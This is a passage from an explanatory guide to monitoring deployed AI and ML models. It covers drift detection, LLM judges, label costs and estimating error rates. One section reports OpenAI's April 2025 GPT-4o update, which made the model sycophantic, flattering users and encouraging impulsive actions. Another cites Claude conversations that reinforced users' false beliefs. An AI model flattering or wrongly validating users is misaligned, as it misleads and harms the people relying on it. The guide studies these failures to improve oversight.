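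Standard drift detectors can raise many false alarms without a lifetime guarantee. Farran created 10,000 artificial data streams, each with a change halfway through, and ran seven detectors from a popular software library at their default settings. Four of them raised an alarm before the change in more than 90% of the streams, though tuning would probably have helped. Farran's own sequential detector, which monitors whether a model's stated probabilities match real outcomes, raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams. ADWIN, a standard detector with no lifetime guarantee, did so in only 0.9%. It also needed only 27 observations to detect an abrupt change, while Farran's detector needed 77. A lifetime guarantee can make detection slower, and a detector may do well without one over a short period.

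### Getting more from few labels

Labels are expensive in medicine, where a doctor may have to review each case. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found plans for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They propose monitoring through a series of formal tests. Developers would first test for a change in the data. If they find one, they would test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, and then look for the groups of patients most affected. The second test raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now.

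Developers can save labels by choosing the most informative cases for experts to review. The shop, for example, could concentrate on purchases made 31 to 60 days ago, the only ones for which the old and new refund periods give different answers. If these make up 5% of conversations, a random sample of 100 would include only about five of them. Developers can also use an early outcome in place of a late one, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days instead of 90.

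The targeted sample has to be weighted before it can represent all conversations. If the sample is drawn from a group that makes up 5% of questions, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong and every other question right, the sample's error rate is 100% but the overall rate is 5%. Dolin and colleagues cite methods for choosing cases that keep the tests valid.

Dolin and colleagues' paper argues for a research programme and does not report a trial of the whole procedure. It covers only predictive models, not language models. The shop's refund change also shows the risk of waiting for an alarm before collecting labels, because a test of the inputs alone would have missed it. The paper includes a separate test for concept drift, but that test needs labels from the start.

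### Output statistics and fixed test questions

Output statistics don't require ground truth either. The shop could count refusals, or track the share of answers that mention each refund period. A sudden rise in answers that mention "60 days" might reveal a bad edit to the prompt. But in the case of request r-4821, the answers stayed the same after the policy changed, so a monitor that looks for changes in the output would have detected nothing unusual.

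A fixed question with a known answer covers that case. The shop could ask its chatbot every hour whether a customer can return a lamp bought 43 days ago. If someone updated the expected answer on 1 January, the first "yes" after that date would expose the error. Repeating the same question also rules out input drift as the cause of a change in the answers.

How soon an hourly test question reveals a fault depends on how the fault is distributed. If one server in ten gives wrong answers and requests reach the servers at random, the test has a 92% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once in a day. If the fault affects one request in 1,000, the test has only a 15% chance of detecting it in a week.

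Fixed questions can also show that a provider has changed its model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a fixed prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They requested a single token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the researchers averaged them over repeated requests and compared periods with a permutation test, which found 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check with the one-letter prompt "x" would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares longer answers.

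The test does not show what changed or whether the answers got worse. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for inputs on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the distribution of its answers.

Test questions need to go through the same deployed system as customers' messages. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Sending a question straight to the underlying model, without X's prompt, would not have revealed any of these problems.

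### Automatic classifiers and the base rate

An automatic classifier, often itself a language model, reads each conversation, or a large sample, and flags those that seem to contain an error. Classifiers can check far more conversations than any team of reviewers could, but when errors are rare, most of the flags will be wrong.

Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, contain a fault. The classifier has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the faulty conversations, and a *false-positive rate* of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of the sound ones:

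| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,790 flags, or about 7%, are right. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 360 hours to check them all. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity.

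The total number of flags is also a poor guide to the number of faults. If the fault rate doubled to 0.2%, the classifier would produce 1,600 true flags and 9,980 false ones, only 7% more flags in total. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.08% would increase the total by about the same amount. To distinguish the two causes, the shop can have people review a random sample of the flags. In a sample of 200, they should normally find about 15 real faults, or about 28 if the fault rate has doubled. They should also review some unflagged conversations, because those contain the 200 faults that the classifier missed.

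### User complaints

Users sometimes notice errors that no monitor was built to detect. In 2025, for example, users complained about Anthropic's models before the company diagnosed the serving faults responsible.

Customers tend to complain late about a false promise of 60 days, and a customer whom the chatbot wrongly turns away may shop elsewhere without complaining. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors. Twelve complaints could mean 60 affected customers if one in five complains, or 600 if one in fifty does. A "report this answer" button that saves the request identifier would at least bring in some complaints earlier and link each one to its trace.

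### How Microsoft's incidents came to light

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services. The researchers selected hundreds of thousands of AI incidents by service name and by words such as "GPT" in the incident's title.

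| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The researchers also classified the causes and remedies of a smaller set of severe AI incidents by hand. Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers wanted to restore service quickly, so they often returned to an earlier version or improvised a fix. They may have fixed the bugs later.

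These figures describe the early years of one company's AI services. Of those services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and they had less varied monitoring, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents compared with 74 for the other services. The higher share of human reports may be due as much to immature monitoring as to any special difficulty of AI. Microsoft withheld the exact counts, and the data don't include incidents that nobody noticed.

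In the newer study by Ranganathan and colleagues, monitors detected 115 of the 156 incidents from April to June 2025, or 74%, before any customer reported them. This is higher than the 61.7% in the older study, but the figures are not comparable because the newer study covers only severe incidents on a single platform over three months.

Neither study measures how well monitors detect wrong answers. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, and they report that users were often the ones to find it. In the newer study, misconfigured models that gave invalid output accounted for only about five of the 156 incidents.

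### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or trivial alarms begin to respond slowly or ignore them, which is called *alert fatigue*. Chen and colleagues report that false alarms cause needless investigations and delay work on real incidents, though they did not measure alert fatigue itself. Genuine alarms can also add to engineers' workload. In 75 of the 156 incidents in the newer study, engineers only monitored the problem, often because it went away by itself, but each incident still took some of their time.

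Badly chosen thresholds are a common source of false alarms. One of Microsoft's monitors reported an incident whenever more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. If 2% of a service's requests normally fail and it receives 100 requests an hour, chance alone would push it over that limit in about 5% of hours, or more than once a day. At 1,000 requests an hour, this would happen less than once a year. Raising the threshold for the low-traffic service would reduce false alarms but hide smaller faults, and Ranganathan and colleagues list low traffic among the reasons why incidents went undetected for longer. Operators could instead measure low-traffic services over longer periods, reserve immediate alarms for faults that someone has to fix at once, and put everything else in a daily queue.

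### Testing the monitor

A monitor that raises no alarms may have stopped working. The simplest check is to plant an error. Once a day, the shop could insert an artificial conversation containing the false promise of 60 days and confirm that the alarm reaches the person on duty. It should mark these conversations so it can exclude them from its error counts.

Measuring a monitor's sensitivity requires planting many errors. If a classifier flags 40 out of 50, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Running the monitor on data known to be error-free gives its false-positive rate. Both measurements need repeating whenever the monitor changes, including when the language model behind a classifier is updated.

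To test their change detector, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise, in steps from slight to severe. They compared each original 1,000 times with itself and 1,000 times with each altered version. The score is the probability that a real change produces a stronger signal than no change, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the earlier method that compares longer answers. The uncertainty ranges of the top two overlap, so the main advantage of their method over the algebra questions is that it costs less.

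Planted errors resemble the errors their designers thought of, so a monitor will probably do worse on real ones. Evidence from real use is scarce. Nirujan and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed had evaluated their mechanisms in realistic production settings. After each real incident, the shop can gather some evidence of its own by running its monitors on the saved traces, including those from before anyone noticed the problem, to see which monitors would have raised an alarm and when.

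## Establishing whether an output was wrong

An alarm gives the shop a reason to open the trace of request r-4821, but someone still has to decide whether the answer was wrong. A reviewer would need to know when the customer bought the lamp, which refund period applied on 14 January, and whether the lamp was faulty, because the law may give customers longer to return faulty goods. The reviewer's verdict is a label. Labels can also come from other sources, each with its own bias:

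| Source of the label | When it arrives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Weeks to years afterwards | Missing for some decisions, and changed by others |
| Expert review | When someone has time, at a cost of minutes or more per case | Some experts are stricter than others |
| User rating | At once, from the users who choose to rate | Measures whether the user liked the answer |
| User behaviour, such as rephrasing a question | At once | Confuses unwelcome answers with wrong ones |
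| LLM judge | At once, for as many outputs as the developer can afford | Can be consistently too strict or too lenient |

For an agent, these labels usually cover only the final result, and finding the faulty step takes labels of another kind.

### Outcomes that arrive late or depend on a definition

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The shop could wait to see which customers ask for a refund after the deadline, but it would not have labels for January's answers until March, and it would get no labels from customers who kept their purchases.

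Even a recorded outcome can depend on a definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compared the model's scores with three official definitions over 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. One definition is used mainly for research, another for hospital quality reporting, and the third for public health surveillance.

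| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Surveillance (ASE) | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The *AUROC* is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If a hospital switched from the research definition of sepsis to the surveillance definition, the AUROC would fall from 0.89 to 0.85, even though the model and the patients were the same. The AUROC was highest under the quality-reporting definition, but the model's alerts were most often right under the research definition, which its developers had used in training. A developer therefore needs to use the same definition when comparing periods.

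### Outcomes that nobody observes

An error rate based only on granted loans leaves out every wrongful refusal. Suppose a lender's model accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers default. The lender knows that 5% of its acceptances were mistakes, but its records don't show how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid.

The lender could estimate the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar records. This requires no new loans, but it assumes that the two groups do not differ in ways the records omit. A more reliable method is to lend to a small random sample of the people the model rejects. If the lender approves 20 of the 400 and 8 of them default, its best estimate is that 60% of the refusals were mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. To narrow that interval, the lender would have to make more loans that its model predicts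 will default.

### Outcomes that the prediction changes

A prediction can also change the outcome later used as its label. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a lender that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant whom its model rates as risky. The higher payments can cause the applicant to default, which makes the prediction look right. In hospitals, the opposite often happens. A sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient never develops sepsis, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

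Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published model that predicts when hospital ward patients will deteriorate. They took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, and marked some of them as treated. If a patient marked as treated had deteriorated, they changed the outcome to "did not deteriorate" with a chosen probability, to represent a treatment that worked. They then scored the same predictions against the altered outcomes.

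As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. The score fell below 0.5, the level expected from random guessing, because successful treatment prevented deterioration in the patients the model had correctly identified as high-risk. The patients who still deteriorated were mostly ones to whom it had given low scores. A hospital that relied on AUROC alone might abandon a model whose score had fallen because it was saving patients.

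To correct for this, Ansari and colleagues estimate what would have happened without the model. Let A be an alert, D a bad outcome, and CE the model's causal effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes, which is negative if the model helps. The share of alerts that were right is P(D|A) − CE/P(A).

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients trigger an alert, and 100 of them deteriorate after treatment. The alerts appear to be right 10% of the time. If the extra treatment prevented 200 other cases, CE is −0.02 and the corrected share of alerts that were right is 0.10 + 0.02/0.10, or 30%. If another 50 patients deteriorated without an alert, the model's apparent sensitivity is 100/150, or 67%, and its corrected sensitivity is 300/350, or 86%.

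The estimates closely followed the true values in the simulations. CE is harder to determine in a real hospital because doctors treat sicker patients more often, so the analysis has to account for every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. Nobody can verify from the data that it has. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

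Another approach is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and measure the model on them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) compares such a group to the control arm of a clinical trial. But once doctors have come to rely on the alerts, withholding them may put patients at risk. Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by running their sepsis model silently, which works only before a system goes into use. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, but the hospitals did not show the scores to clinicians.

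*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes tracking a measure that treatment decisions distort less, such as calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies among similar patients. This approach also depends on assumptions about why doctors treat some patients and not others. Developers who doubt that a system's predictions change outcomes can test this with the experiment in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which intervenes on a limited number of cases. The paper suggests repeating the experiment at intervals because the answer may change.

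### Experts disagree, and their time is expensive

Expert reviewers can label a case without waiting for an outcome, but they do not always agree. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because two reviewers who each marked a random 5% of answers as wrong would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement using the formula (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each mark 5% of answers as wrong and agree on 94% of all answers, kappa is only 0.37.

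Published agreement values are often higher. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable patterns in AI replies, pairs of people checked 90 replies for specific violations. They agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies. Kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, but the interval for reframing ran from 0.39 to 0.85.

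The shop can reduce disagreement by writing down its standard, including which policy applied on which date. It should also have two people label some of the same conversations, without telling them which version of the chatbot produced each answer or showing them any monitor's results.

The number of labels is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in its error rate from p₁ to p₂ by labelling a random sample in each of two periods. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number it needs per period is about

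n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2.0% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 labels in each of the two periods compared. At two minutes per label, that is 460 hours of work per period. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes only about 1,140 labels per period, so a small team can find large changes but will usually miss small ones. Rao and colleagues list difficulty scaling up human monitoring alongside rapid rollouts as one of the barriers practitioners reported.

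### Ratings and user behaviour

Users supply labels for free, but their reactions may have little to do with whether an answer was right. A customer who is wrongly told that a shop's refund period is 60 days is pleased and gives a thumbs-up. A customer who is correctly told that the refund period has ended may give a thumbs-down, or rephrase the question in the hope of a better answer. If the shop treated ratings or rephrasing as ground truth, it would mislabel both answers.

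The users who rate answers are also not a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 customers are annoyed, and 10% of the annoyed customers rate the answer but only 1% of the satisfied ones do, the result would be 5 thumbs-down and about 10 thumbs-up. The apparent rate of dissatisfaction would be 33% instead of 5%. Redesigning the rating button could change that figure even if the answers stayed the same.

In some conversations the user cannot yet know whether the advice was good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might weaken users' own judgement, for example by scripting their messages to a partner. Users rated these conversations above the baseline. The study also found about 50 cases where users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many of these users then expressed regret. A rating given before the message was sent would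 not have reflected that regret. Users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed mostly kept believing them, so even a later rating might not have revealed the error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data, and also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, a model writes answers and software adjusts it to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

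OpenAI then reviewed the update. Its fixed test sets generally gave good results, and so did its A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

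The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and other signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company found that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

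Press accounts suggest there were clearer warnings. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that one candidate version won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly warned that this version was too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

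On either account, ratings and return visits failed as ground truth because they measured approval, and flattery raises approval. Using ratings in both training and testing made this worse, because the A/B test was likely to reward the same bias that training had added. It is less certain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, since OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and its account includes no experiment that removes only the rating signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

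A thumbs-down is still a good reason for a person to read the conversation because, as OpenAI observes, it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the answer was right. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

### How reliable LLM judges are

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system. The shop could give a judge the customer's message, the order record, the chatbot's answer and the current refund policy, and ask whether the answer was right. The judge needs its own source for the policy, because it would also approve "60 days" if it relied on the outdated page that caused the chatbot's error.

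Several recent studies found that judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, close to the 88.9% agreement between humans. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts on three kinds of score. The judges' kappas were between 0.77 and 0.84, each within the range for pairs of experts on the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96, with a median of 0.83. However, one judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases agreed with the majority of experts in only 51%.

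A judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still give an inaccurate error rate, because its mistakes may be mostly of one kind. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, but it marked 37.9% of the answers as wrong, compared with 28.0% for the humans. It tended to reject answers that were factually consistent but lacked detail.

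*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the opposite bias, toward leniency. Clinicians and four LLM judges assessed whether 50 replies handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52% of them, and the judges' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The evidence of leniency was weaker when the judges were compared with the more lenient clinician. Adding more judges did not help in this sample, because judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

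### Correcting a judge's error count

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity and its *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate. If the true error rate is θ, the judge flags a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

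θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers as wrong, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 4.6%. Per 10,000 answers, the judge flags about 323 of the 462 wrong answers and about 477 correct ones.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity is 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is only 1.6%. At 92% it is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. A team that measured specificity on a few dozen answers could not tell these cases apart.

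*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. In the paper's simulations, the judge recognised 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. For most accuracies, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time throughout.

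A correct interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose people label 500 random answers, find 23 wrong, and use the labels to estimate that the judge has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Even if the judge has graded 100,000 answers, the interval for the corrected error rate of 4.6% runs from about 1.4% to 7.8%. The 500 human labels alone give a narrower interval, from about 2.8% to 6.4%.

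Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the human labels used to calibrate it. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the error rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. The error rate has to lie between about 17% and 83% if both are 90%, and between about 6% and 94% if both are 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, though one judge did on AlpacaEval, another set of tests. A judge would have to be extremely accurate to meet it for a deployed system with an error rate of a few percent.

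### Combining judge scores with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a refined version called PPI++ as

estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate overall − judge's flag rate in the sample).

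Suppose people find errors in 5.0% of 500 random answers. The judge flags 9.0% of the same 500 answers but only 8.0% of all answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more errors than usual. The original form of the method (λ = 1) subtracts this difference of 1.0 percentage point from 5.0%, giving an estimate of 4.0%.

The weight λ should be smaller for a weaker judge. The best λ is approximately θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)], where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the shop's judge, J is 0.65 and the best λ is about 0.39, so the estimate becomes 4.6%. If the judge were no better than guessing, J and λ would both be zero, and the estimate would be the error rate from human review.

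With 500 human labels alone, the margin of error is about ±1.8 percentage points. Adding this judge's scores widens it to ±2.2 points with λ = 1 but narrows it to ±1.6 with λ = 0.39. With the lower λ, 500 labels plus the judge's scores are as precise as about 670 labels alone, which is a useful saving but far from enough to replace human labelers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator for yes-or-no labels.

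Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human labels are correct and that they cover a random sample of the answers whose error rate the shop wants to know. Old labels can violate the second assumption. Suppose the shop measured the gap between judge and humans in January, when the true error rate was 4.6% and the judge flagged 8.0% of answers. In February the true rate rises to 10%, and the judge flags 11.5%. Subtracting January's gap of 3.4 points gives 8.1%, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 10% because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

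However, sensitivity and specificity can change when the developer replaces the model. Fiedler had two judges grade answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 trailed by 12.7 and 11.5 points in their uncorrected scores. Applying the Rogan-Gladen estimator with one calibration shared between the models widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero.

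PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, PPI++ performed well but the shared correction still produced a false difference. These results cover only two subjects from one benchmark, but they show that if the shop changed its chatbot's model and kept using the old calibration, it might mistake an improvement for a regression. It should therefore collect new human labels from each version before comparing them.

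### Choosing which answers to label

If the shop labels a targeted sample instead of a random one, it should weight each label by one divided by the probability of selecting that case. Suppose the judge flags 8,000 of 100,000 conversations, and people label 250 of the flagged ones and 250 of the others:

| | Conversations | Labelled | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
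| Flagged | 8,000 | 250 | 101 | 32 | 3,232 |
| Not flagged | 92,000 | 250 | 4 | 368 | 1,472 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 105 | | 4,704 |

Ignoring the weights would give an error rate of 105/500, or 21%, instead of the weighted rate of 4.7%, which has a margin of about ±1.5 points. Calculating the weighted rate does not require the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because people check both groups directly.

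Labelling more of the flagged conversations would find more errors to fix but would not give the best estimate of the error rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where finding one more error would add 368 to the estimated total. Labelling about 130 flagged and 370 unflagged conversations would reduce the margin of error to about ±1.3 points.

Every conversation must have some chance of selection, since no weight can correct for a group that nobody samples. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, the estimate would leave out about 1,400 errors. The shop should also save each conversation's selection probability with its label, because later analysts cannot calculate the weights without it. Other methods try to estimate the error rate with no new labels.

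## Estimating the error rate without labels

A lender that waits years to learn who defaults has labels for its old borrowers but none for its current ones. Several methods estimate the model's current error rate from the old labelled cases, the inputs arriving now, and the model's predictions for those inputs. Each assumes that something has stayed the same since the labelled period.

### Why every method needs an assumption

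Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 1,000 questions in a week. In 100 of the answers, it tells a customer who bought an item 31 to 60 days ago that they can still get a refund. The other 900 answers are right. If the refund period is 60 days, the error rate is 0%. If the shop has just shortened the period to 30 days, the error rate is 10%. The messages and answers are identical in both cases, so any estimate based only on them will be the same for both and wrong for at least one.

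Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a developer cannot work out the current accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without further assumptions, even if they know the exact distribution of the old inputs and answers, and of the current inputs. These assumptions must leave only one possible P(y|X), the probability of each correct answer given the input. No single method therefore works for every kind of change.

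Two common assumptions can lead to different error-rate estimates from the same data. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but P(y|X) does not, so there is data drift without concept drift. Under *label shift*, the frequency of each correct answer changes, but the mix of inputs that share a correct answer, P(X|y), does not.

Suppose the lender's model predicts default for anyone who has recently missed a payment. Of 1,000 old borrowers, 100 defaulted, 80 of them after missing a payment. The other 900 repaid, although 90 of them had missed one. The model was therefore wrong about 20 + 90 = 110 borrowers. Among 1,000 current borrowers, 310 have missed a payment, up from 170:

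| | Old borrowers | Current, under covariate shift | Current, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 170 | 310 | 310 |
| Default | 100 | 163 | 300 |
| Wrong predictions | 110 (11.0%) | 181 (18.1%) | 130 (13.0%) |

The lender sees 310 missed payments under either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, more people miss a payment, but those who do are as likely to default as before. Under label shift, three times as many people default, but defaulters and repayers each miss payments at the same rate as before.

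### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* counts an old case more heavily if cases like it have become more common. Under covariate shift, old case i gets the weight w(xᵢ) = P_now(xᵢ)/P_old(xᵢ), and the estimated error rate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)eᵢ,

where eᵢ is 1 if the old prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. In the lender's case, borrowers who missed a payment get a weight of 310/170, or 1.82, and the others get 690/830, or 0.83. Applying these weights to the 90 and 20 old errors gives the 18.1% in the table.

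Real inputs have too many features for this kind of counting, so developers instead train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from current ones. If the classifier gives an old input a probability h of being current, that input's weight is (n_old/n_now) × h/(1 − h).

Under label shift, the weights are P_now(y)/P_old(y). The lender can work out the current default rate from the model's predictions. The model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, so if it flags 31% of cases overall, the default rate is 30%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the same arithmetic.

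The weights are undefined for inputs that never occurred in the old data. When the two periods differ greatly, a few old cases get very large weights, which makes the estimate erratic.

Faulty data can also mislead importance weighting. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They measured performance with *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the subscribers who leave and raises few false alarms. When they increased the share of less active users, the F1 estimate from importance weighting was off by only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a failed database join by setting the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero. Importance weighting was now off by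 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated active users with missing records like genuinely inactive ones, who leave more often.

### Averaging calibrated confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence score s, between 0 and 1, to each prediction. The scores are *calibrated* if a share s of the predictions with score s are correct, so that nine in ten predictions scored 0.9 are correct. The estimated error rate is then the average of 1 − s. If a model makes 700 predictions at 0.98, 200 at 0.90 and 100 at 0.60, it should make 14 + 20 + 40 = 74 errors, or 7.4%.

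*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate is right on average if the scores are calibrated on the current data, and derives a confidence interval for it. If the errors are independent, the number of errors has a variance of Σ s(1 − s), here 55.7, which gives a 95% interval from about 5.9% to 8.9% for the error rate. The interval accounts only for random variation, so the true error rate can lie far outside it if the model has become overconfident.

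Developers calibrate a model by fitting a curve from its raw scores to the share of correct predictions in labelled data, but the curve may no longer fit after the inputs change. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduce Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which fits the curve to old cases using importance weights that reflect the current mix of inputs. Apart from sampling noise, its estimate of the model's accuracy can be off by at most the average calibration error on the current data. The method still assumes any shift is covariate shift, and it needs more labelled data as the number of features grows.

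### Average thresholded confidence

The method that Garg and colleagues propose, *average thresholded confidence*, doesn't interpret the scores as probabilities. It uses labelled data to find a threshold t such that

share of old scores below t = old error rate,

and then estimates the current error rate as the share of current scores below t.

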